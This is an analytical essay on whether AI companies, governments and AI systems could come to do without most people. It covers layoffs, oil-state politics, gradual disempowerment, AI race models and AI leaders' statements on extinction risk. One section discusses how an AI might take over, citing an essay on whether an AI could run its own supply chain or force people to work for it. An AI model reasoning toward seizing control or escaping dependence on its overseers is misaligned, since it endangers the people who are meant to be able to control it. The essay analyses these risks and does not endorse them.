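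In February 2026 the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *AI layoffs may hurt companies too, not just workers* that 98 companies had laid off more than 92,000 people between January and late April. That count does not separate layoffs caused by AI from the rest, and even if AI had caused them all, they would amount to fewer than one in a thousand American workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early signs that AI is affecting entry-level workers most, but they describe their trap as a weakness in the economy, not a crisis that has begun.

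They also propose falling profits during mass layoffs as a way to recognise it. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without something like their model. In February 2026, however, companies were gaining at their workers' expense and had not yet begun to hurt one another's profits. Lichtenberg quotes analysts at the Bank of America Institute who found that productivity gains were going to profits while the workers' share of national income fell.

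At that stage AI was also adding to demand. *Progress and peril*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, credits AI investment and optimism about AI with supporting global growth until war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies in late February 2026. The war makes later figures harder to interpret, since an energy shock also causes job losses. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, thinks high share prices have raised American spending more than data-centre construction has, because shareholders feel richer and spend more. He considers both sources of spending fragile. If he is right, AI could disappoint investors and cause a slump well before it replaced enough workers to cause one.

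Automation could hurt workers without causing a slump. In Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described it. Allen believes that Britain and America have been in another one since the early 1970s, long before modern AI. Neither pause destroyed demand, and many companies prospered through both. If AI prolonged the present one, wages could lag behind output for decades without giving the companies that replaced workers any reason to fear for their sales.

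## Oil states, and companies that may stop needing people

The firms in the layoff model hurt themselves because the workers they laid off were also their customers. A company or government whose income didn't depend on those people could let them become poor and lose little. Governments funded by oil are the closest historical test of this, and some researchers expect AI to put other governments, and the AI companies, in a similar position. These researchers fear economic and social breakdown for most people, which could end in a permanent loss of human control or in extinction.

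### Why oil money weakens the public

A government that taxes its people's work, like the lasting ruler in Olson's theory, has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and in business. Its need for taxes also gives the people bargaining power. In early modern England and France, subjects demanded a say in government when their kings tried to raise taxes.

A government that sells oil can avoid this bargain. The wells need few workers, the buyers are mostly foreign, and the money goes straight to the treasury. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its government is funded by rent from a resource. Oil sales have at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other Arab states.

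*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes three ways oil could keep a country from becoming democratic. The government can tax lightly and hand out favours, so fewer people press it to account for itself. It can pay for more police and soldiers. And the country can grow rich on oil without the social changes that usually help bring about democracy.

He tested the link on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, asking whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score, from 0 to 10, five years later. He allowed for the country's income, its earlier score, the size of its Muslim population and its membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming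 employs many people and brings the treasury less money.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that yields $10 billion of oil a year. Ross estimates that it would lose 0.93 points if its people earn $800 a year each, but only 0.16 if they earn $8,000.

The evidence on taxes is weaker. Countries that relied more on taxing income, profits and goods were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand democracy.

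### The challenge and the reply

Countries differ in ways that statistical controls can't capture, and Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo did the same in 2011 with data going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had either benefited politically from their resources or been unaffected.

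Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with them about the years before the 1970s. Until 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year. For decades afterwards, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms.

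From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil countries. The effect after 1980 also appeared when they compared each country with its own past. Andersen and Ross objected that Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 countries had no comparison group. Those countries had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

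Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In 2017, Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and sided with Andersen and Ross, while O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning in which the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) made the narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is easier to defend than the idea that oil ruins democracies.

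The timing supports the theory, because the effect appeared when governments began to receive the money. It also suggests that a lot depends on who collects the profits from AI. If AI companies kept most of them, governments would still have to tax somebody else, and the companies, rather than governments, could do without the public.

### Norway and Oman

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It saved much of the oil income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that compares AI to oil.

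However, Norway has always needed its people. Oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still staff the army, the courts and the ministries. Norway's good institutions coped with a large oil income, but nobody knows whether such institutions would survive in a state that needed hardly anyone.

Rulers' fear of revolt can also protect people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of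 revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

### The same argument about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they cannot run without human labour, and less because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. The influence of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need human labour.

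Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Companies first stop recruiting juniors, then dismiss the ones they have, and later replace managers too. Companies that refuse lose business to competitors that use the AI. Once people expect to be replaced, they have less reason to pay for training, which makes the AI harder to do without.

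For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour. If AI does the work, that money goes to the owners of AI models, computing power, land and energy. Drago and Laine expect AI developers to become the new rentiers, because companies and states everywhere would pay them for the AI that replaced their workers.

Governments would in turn depend more on taxing AI profits, and would earn less from educating people or keeping them in work. AI could also replace soldiers, police and officials, who can now refuse an order. Drago and Laine think this makes AI more dangerous than oil. An oil state still needs people to run it, and has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out.

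Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. People might live well on shares or state payments but have very little say over the economy. Or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they could not afford necessities. In either case, people as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

The comparison with oil is loose in one respect. Drago and Laine treat taxes on AI profits as something like oil money, but Ross grouped taxes on company profits with taxes on wages, as revenue associated with democracy. The oil studies don't show that Drago and Laine are right, though they may be, because a government that depended on taxes from three or four companies would listen to those companies.

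### Objections and replies

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled after replacing half of all office workers, there would still be many workers for governments to tax and companies to hire. A delay would give people time to respond, but would not remove the danger if progress resumed.

Another objection is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but the state will have no incentive to fund the school. This answers the objection for families with no money of their own, but families with savings or shares could still hire a teacher. The reply therefore depends on most people having already lost both their incomes and their influence over public spending.

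Voters could also tax AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might protect incomes, but warn that citizens would then depend on a state that needed them less. Drago and Laine add that a country paying a generous basic income could fall behind its rivals. Neither objection is decisive. Pensioners in rich democracies live largely on state payments and are still a powerful group of voters. But their power depends on governments respecting elections, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing so if they no longer needed the public's cooperation.

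AI might make goods so plentiful that nobody has to be poor. Drago and Laine agree that this would reduce the harm, but they would not count on people staying comfortable if they had no power.

Both works treat the outcome as avoidable. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and want ordinary people to control more of it. Kulveit and colleagues are gloomier, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for avoiding the outcome.

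### An economy without mass customers

Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, which raises the question of who would buy anything if most households had no wages. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that earlier machines took over narrow tasks while people moved into more complex ones. AI, by contrast, could compete with people at nearly all mental work. If it did, household buying power would fall along with wages unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

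Total spending need not fall, however. Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100. Workers earn and spend $60, while owners, companies and the government spend the other $40. Automation then cuts the workers' income to $10. If the others spend the extra $50 on data centres, power stations and private estates, sales still come to $100. In the economy Drago and Laine describe, the café chain becomes irrelevant while the landlord and the energy company make more money than ever. They suggest that rich owners might want to colonise Mars, and that states and companies would spend heavily on their security.

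Companies could also sell mostly to one another. A mine sells metal to a robot factory, and the factory sells robots to the mine. Both can keep growing without selling anything to households, as long as somebody wants them to grow. Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) extends this idea to an economy detached from humans altogether. Kulveit and colleagues cite him for the idea that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves", in which case even the rich owners would no longer be needed.

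So an economy could in principle run without mass consumers, but the change would be dangerous for the companies too. If wages fell before owners found other things to buy, the economy would slump, as in the Citrini scenario, and an AI developer would have to survive the slump before it could profit from the new economy.

A company that expected to survive a collapse would have less reason to be careful. In the first section's invented example, a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything in a collapse, so cutting the risk of collapse by 5 percentage points was worth $50 billion. If the company could keep 60 per cent of its value by selling to other companies and to governments, the same cut would be worth $20 billion. This applies to an economic breakdown but not to extinction, in which the company would still lose everything.

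### What an AI developer needs now

Frontier developers are far from that independence. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for investors has more than 90 pages of risks, which include catastrophic harm from AI but also many ordinary dependencies, according to NDTV Profit.

Anthropic depends on advanced chips made in Taiwan, mainly by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A natural disaster, a conflict with China, a power failure or a trade restriction could cut off the supply. Anthropic also needs electricity and water for data centres, and public opposition could make both harder to get. It relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and the big cloud providers also sell AI models that compete with its own.

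Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If they used less, its income would fall faster than its bills, and it might default on its financing agreements. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic buys computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so even a quick exit would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion. They also list a 20-year lease on a data-centre campus in Kentucky.

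An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it spreads its computing over several providers. But the analyst distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has permits and power. Even a company with several suppliers needs a working electricity grid.

Many of Anthropic's customers are companies. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts annual recurring revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at $2.5 billion and rising. It describes the company's reliance on business customers who buy coding tools as a risk. Anthropic depends on household spending through these customers, even where it sells nothing to households.

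Technology companies have also needed skilled staff badly enough to offer them share options, free meals and laundry. Drago and Laine take this as a sign of workers' bargaining power, though they think AI's progress at programming may already be weakening it.

A war over Taiwan or a long power failure could therefore ruin a developer quickly, so the developer has good reason to avoid one. Mass poverty may threaten it less, because chip engineers, electricians and a few thousand large customers are a small part of the population, and a developer could keep them paid and supplied while many other people lost their incomes. The East India Company likewise kept collecting taxes from the survivors of a famine.

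### Would an AI system need people?

A related argument concerns the AI system's interests instead of the company's. AI Impacts, a research group, argued in an essay that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably destroy itself as well. People run and repair the power stations that supply its electricity. Its processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires a global supply chain that depends on knowledge much of which exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

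A very capable AI might learn to do all this itself. The essay replies that the AI would have to practise first, because otherwise it would be staking its future on untested skills, and that people would notice it running chip factories and power grids. The AI might instead persuade or force the necessary people to work for it, but it would need a great many of them in different countries. The essay also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

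A commenter objected that the essay exaggerated the difficulties because it never tried to solve them from the AI's point of view. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for a while, and thought the interesting question was how long.

The economist Joshua Gans argues that AI is so valuable to people that they are not slowing it down. They would therefore have no reason to threaten a superintelligent AI, and it would have no need to kill them in self-defence. But an AI that people find useful may still have no use for them, and it might harm them for other reasons, such as wanting the land and energy they use.

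AI Impacts makes the better case, but people are protected only as long as machines cannot do the work. Its argument depends on people noticing an AI that practises running its own supply chain. If companies automated chip factories and power stations to save money, that practice would happen in the open, and people would fund it. An AI that depended on a few hundred thousand technicians would also have no such reason to keep the other eight billion people alive.

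### What could fade first

Developers will probably be able to do without office staff first. Drago and Laine think one or two more leaps in AI's performance could make technology companies largely automatable, while robots lag behind. Developers would depend on mass consumers for longer, because owners and other companies would have to replace so much consumer spending. Developers should need people in chip factories and power stations longest, because replacing them requires machines that can do skilled physical work in many places.

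If that order is right, a developer could stop needing a prosperous public well before it could operate without a working power grid. It would still want peace and reliable electricity, but it would lose less if most people became poor.

| People a developer or government needs | What could replace them | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff | AI agents | Companies grow while they hire few graduates |
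| Mass consumers | Spending by owners, companies and governments | Household spending falls far below 70 per cent of GDP without a slump |
| Working taxpayers | Taxes on AI profits | Company taxes supply a much larger share of revenue |
| Soldiers and officials | Drones and automated administration | Governments keep control with far fewer of them |
| Chip and power workers | Robots | A chip factory or power grid runs for months without people |

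Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine would see a rise towards the figures for oil states as a sign that the curse they describe had begun. A rise alone could mislead, because company taxes also go up when profits are high, and Norway gets 30 per cent of its revenue from oil without neglecting its people.

Labour's share of national income is a better guide, since it has long stayed near 60 per cent in America. The fall that analysts reported in early 2026 could be the start of a lasting decline or an ordinary fluctuation. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. These measures could show a loss of human influence even while household incomes were still rising.

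## AI leaders who say they could die too, and build anyway

Even if an AI company could do without workers and customers, human extinction would kill the people who run it. Some AI leaders have been warning about this for more than ten years. Several say they believe in the danger and build AI anyway, unlike the bankers of 2008, who mostly did not believe that a crash was coming.

### What they have said

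Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, as Galef reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (2015). Six months later he helped to found OpenAI.

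Altman has not always been so blunt. When he addressed Congress in May 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns, but not extinction, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in Salon (2023), that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it too.

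Dario Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10 and 25 per cent. In September 2025 he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". According to Mint, this covered severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as threats to human existence. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

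On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

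Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* reports that he considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

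Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no proof or specific examples. That is a fair complaint about Coxon's charge of recklessness. But colleagues who still worked at Anthropic, writing under their own names, supported his account of what insiders believe. They could all still be wrong about the danger.

### Someone else would build it

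In June 2025, Musk explained why he was building AI after once warning that it was "far more dangerous than nukes". He said he had held back because he did not want "to make Terminator real", but then decided that AI was being developed whether he took part or not. He said "I'd rather be a participant" than a spectator.

In the rule from the first section, Musk was saying that his D was close to zero.

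This reasoning works best for an individual engineer. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) imagine an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. If she resigns, OpenAI will carry on without her, and even if it closed, Google would continue the work. If she stays, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary and may end up on the winning team. Other researchers can reason the same way, and together they build the AI they consider dangerous.

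Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, but they find this account somewhat overdone. They accept that it partly explains the behaviour of Musk and some engineers, but doubt that it is the main reason at most of the companies. AI researchers now often say that China would build the technology first if they did not, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. They also think that someone who truly expected both outcomes to be horrible would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. This second objection is weaker now, because several AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026.

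A founder also has more influence than an engineer. OpenAI's success gave its rivals a reason to hurry, and Musk added another competitor when he decided to take part. Amodei called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable" in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. But some of the progress that looks inevitable to each developer happens because other developers also thought it was inevitable and went ahead.

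### Better a careful developer than a careless one

Anthropic's reason for building is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it may matter a great deal who builds it. A company that takes the danger seriously can test safety methods on the most capable models, hire people who would otherwise work for a rival, and show governments which precautions are practical. If it stopped, the least worried company would take the lead. On this view, the company's D is negative.

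This is a serious argument, and it could explain why Hubinger stays. A person can think that his employer has no adequate plan and still think that the world would be worse off if it closed. Amodei does not claim that the arrangement is good. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Amodei is uneasy about a few AI leaders, himself included, making decisions about the technology's future. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei told CNN after Coxon resigned, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

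Every developer can think of itself as the careful one. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 because he trusted none of the existing companies. At most one of these companies can be the safest, but each new one added a competitor.

Coxon said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, while many at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He called Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, and thought a private company should not be deciding whether to take it.

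Altman distrusts the approach for another reason. He told Politico in October 2026 that letting one laboratory hold dangerous AI and share out the gains, as some people want, would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied that the rules it proposes apply only to the most advanced models. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both statements.

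### A race in which disaster hits everyone

Distrust of this kind is central to the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, every team suffers the same disaster.

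If the AI is safe, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins and 1 − e if a rival wins, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, the payoff is 0, whichever team causes it. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, so it has no reason to skimp on safety, while a team with an e of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 1 percentage point. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing, so the cut gains it 0.01 × e × s. But if it wins, which happens once in n races with n teams, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, and this costs it 0.01 × 1/n. The two effects balance when

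s = 1 / (n × e)

Two bitter rivals with an e of 1 therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five such rivals choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, two rivals take every precaution, but five still run a 60 per cent risk.

The table gives the chance of disaster in the same example when the teams know more.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
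|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak can win only by dropping precautions. If all abilities are public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk. In this example, ignorance is always safest. When the rivalry is milder, though, it is safer for every team to know all the abilities than for each to know only its own.

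Extra teams usually add to the danger too. Occasionally they reduce it, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more skilled and can be more cautious without losing. The danger also shrinks when skill matters more than risk-taking. If abilities ranged from 0 to 2 in the example, two bitter rivals who knew nothing about their own or each other's abilities would take full precautions.

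The teams here all know that a disaster would ruin them, know the odds, and can improve those odds by being careful. They still take enormous risks, because they also care about which of them wins. An e of 1 is surely too high for real companies, since it describes a leader who considers a rival's success as bad as dying. The results for an e of 0.5 are more relevant, and with five teams they are still alarming.

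The 2025 models in the first section differ from Armstrong's mainly in what a player can achieve by waiting. Tan's players cannot reduce the danger by holding back, whereas Armstrong's teams can reduce it but take too few precautions. Abraham and colleagues model a race that has not started. AI developers are already racing but can still choose how much to test, so Armstrong's assumption probably fits them better than the other two.

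However, the model allows no agreements or inspections, and each team chooses its safety level only once. All safety work in the model also slows a team down, but in practice some of it improves the product, since customers want AI that follows instructions. The harmful knowledge in the model is about teams' abilities. AI developers publish test scores from which rivals can judge how close the race is, whereas America's nuclear operators showed one another how safely they ran their plants.

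### A gamble with a large prize

Some leaders say that success would be worth a risk. Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He meant hacks, scams and misuse, and he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. His position is reasonable for ordinary harm, but it does not explain why anyone would build a system they thought might kill everyone. To justify building one, Altman has to believe that OpenAI can keep the chance of losing control very low.

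Amodei has been more willing to weigh the risk of catastrophe. In 2023 he estimated a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything would go fine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI could help to cure most diseases and double the human lifespan.

With a prize like that, even a selfish person who expects that a disaster would kill him too might take the risk. Suppose he can expect 40 more years of life, and safe AI would give him 100. If he builds it now with a 25 per cent chance of dying at once, he can expect 75 years on average. Counting only his own years, he would accept any risk below 60 per cent.

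But the same calculation gives him no reason to hurry. If ten years of safety work would cut the risk from 25 to 5 per cent, and he was confident of living through those years, waiting would give him about 95 years. A selfish man with these hopes would build now only if he thought the safety work would fail, or that a rival would use the ten years to build it first. The calculation also leaves out eight billion other people, who would face the same risk without having agreed to it.

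A few people in the field don't regard human extinction as a great loss. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems took over and killed everyone. The mutual vulnerability argument doesn't apply to anyone who believes this, but most AI leaders say human extinction would be a great loss.

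Musk has given a stranger reason for building AI. He said he thinks it will probably be good for humanity, but he has partly accepted that it might not be. Even if it turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

### Whether they feel the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think that many leaders don't quite believe what they say. A person can follow an argument that AI will cause human extinction, repeat it sincerely and still not expect extinction the way he expects traffic when crossing a road. They apply the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to Altman's 2015 remark. They argue that someone who pictured his friends and their children dying would not have gone on to mention great companies.

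They also think the field has grown used to risks that other engineers would refuse. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure for the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, 10 per cent, is 10,000 times that limit.

Something similar happened in medicine. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades. Anaesthetists knew about the deaths but treated each one as bad luck, because the rate looked low for surgery. Simple monitoring standards later cut the rate about a hundredfold.

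It is also not rare for inventors to harm themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian who built a rocket car in the 1920s, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no elaborate theory is needed to explain why people would do something dangerous when it brings them money and admiration for years before it hurts them.

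This fits human behaviour well, but it is a guess about what particular people feel, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one. Two insiders' accounts count against it. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press but "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If they are right, the people at the top are frightened, and their conduct is due more to a failure of influence than to a failure of belief.

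The mortgage managers' homes showed what they expected of house prices. Nobody has found an equally good test of what AI leaders expect. Coxon's own departure is a small one, because he gave up his Anthropic shares, according to Forlini. He left after only a few months, before his first shares vested, so he gave up money he had not yet earned, though probably a lot of it.

### Warnings as marketing

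If the warnings were only advertising, the leaders would not expect to die, and their decision to keep building would need no explanation. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours established companies. Others argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's share sale, and some people saw it as a calculated use of fear.

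Companies do profit from seeming powerful, and even Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that talk of the end of the world helped some founders raise money around 2015. But if AI leaders warned of extinction to sell AI, Altman would have had every reason to mention it to Congress in 2023, when legislators were asking him how to regulate AI, and he did not. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and Amazon also profit from AI, so they would presumably give the same warnings, but they have mostly dismissed the idea that it could kill everyone.

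A leader can also believe a warning and benefit from giving it. In any case, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the leader's motives are no evidence of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists working on the atomic bomb had also asked whether their invention might kill everyone, themselves included. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of them in Berkeley to discuss the bomb's design. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion could heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion would release more heat, the reaction would spread, and the atmosphere would burn.

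Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon concluded that this was practically impossible, because hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. The scientists at Los Alamos, where the Americans built the bomb, kept checking. At the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the test. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

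Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed this account because he thought physics made ignition impossible. If Compton set that limit, Hubinger's 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times as high.

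The physicists believed that Germany, a dangerous rival, was building a bomb too. Their example doesn't show that sharing the atmosphere made them responsible, because the calculation gave them the answer they wanted and nobody found out whether Compton would have stopped. Checking also took only a few people some months and caused no delay.

The physicists could also work from measurements and established laws, which gave Bethe's conclusion more authority than anyone's opinion about AI. Even so, such physics could be wrong. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb that American scientists expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so an AI leader who wanted to follow Compton's rule would have no reliable number to apply it to.

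### Sitting out a partial collapse

A rich person might hope to survive an economic and social breakdown, though not extinction. Altman told Tad Friend, for a New Yorker profile in 2016, that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks, and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. The disasters he feared included a synthetic virus, a nuclear war over scarce resources and an attack by AI. He also had an arrangement with the investor Peter Thiel to fly to Thiel's property in New Zealand in an emergency.

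Altman was not unusual. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some insurance of this kind. A leader who expects to stay safe during a breakdown has a smaller V than his employees and customers, and so has less reason to prevent the breakdown.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff opens *Survival of the Richest* (2022) with five wealthy men who paid him to come to a desert resort and answer their questions. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would be the better refuge. They worried most, with good reason, about how to control their guards once money was worthless. They considered putting locks on the food that only they could open, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots. Rushkoff suggested that they treat their guards very well now. He thinks these men had come to see wealth as a way to escape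 the damage that they and people like them do. One meeting with five unnamed men cannot show how common this attitude is, and Rushkoff does not identify any of them as running an AI company.

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014) found a similar danger in a simple mathematical model called HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics). A society of workers and elites lives off a natural resource and stores the surplus as wealth. When the resource runs down, the workers go hungry first. The elites live on the stored wealth for some time, so they have no reason to change course until it is too late to prevent the collapse, which kills them too. Critics objected that the model has only four equations, that nobody had fitted it to a real society, and that its elites produce nothing. NASA, whose funding had supported some of the work, said that it had not commissioned or reviewed the study and did not endorse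 its conclusions. The model shows that insulation from harm could delay a response, but not how often this happens.

A well-stocked house could probably get its owner through a few months of riots or an epidemic. After that he would need spare parts, medicine, fuel and a doctor, all of which come from the economy that has broken down. He would also depend on his guards, who would have little reason to keep obeying him.

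OpenAI could not operate from Big Sur without customers, chips, a power grid and several thousand staff, and its shares would be worthless without a market to trade them. So a shelter reduces what a leader expects to lose only if he mainly values staying alive. A leader who already has enough money, and who runs a company because he wants power and finds the work interesting, would still lose most of what he works for.

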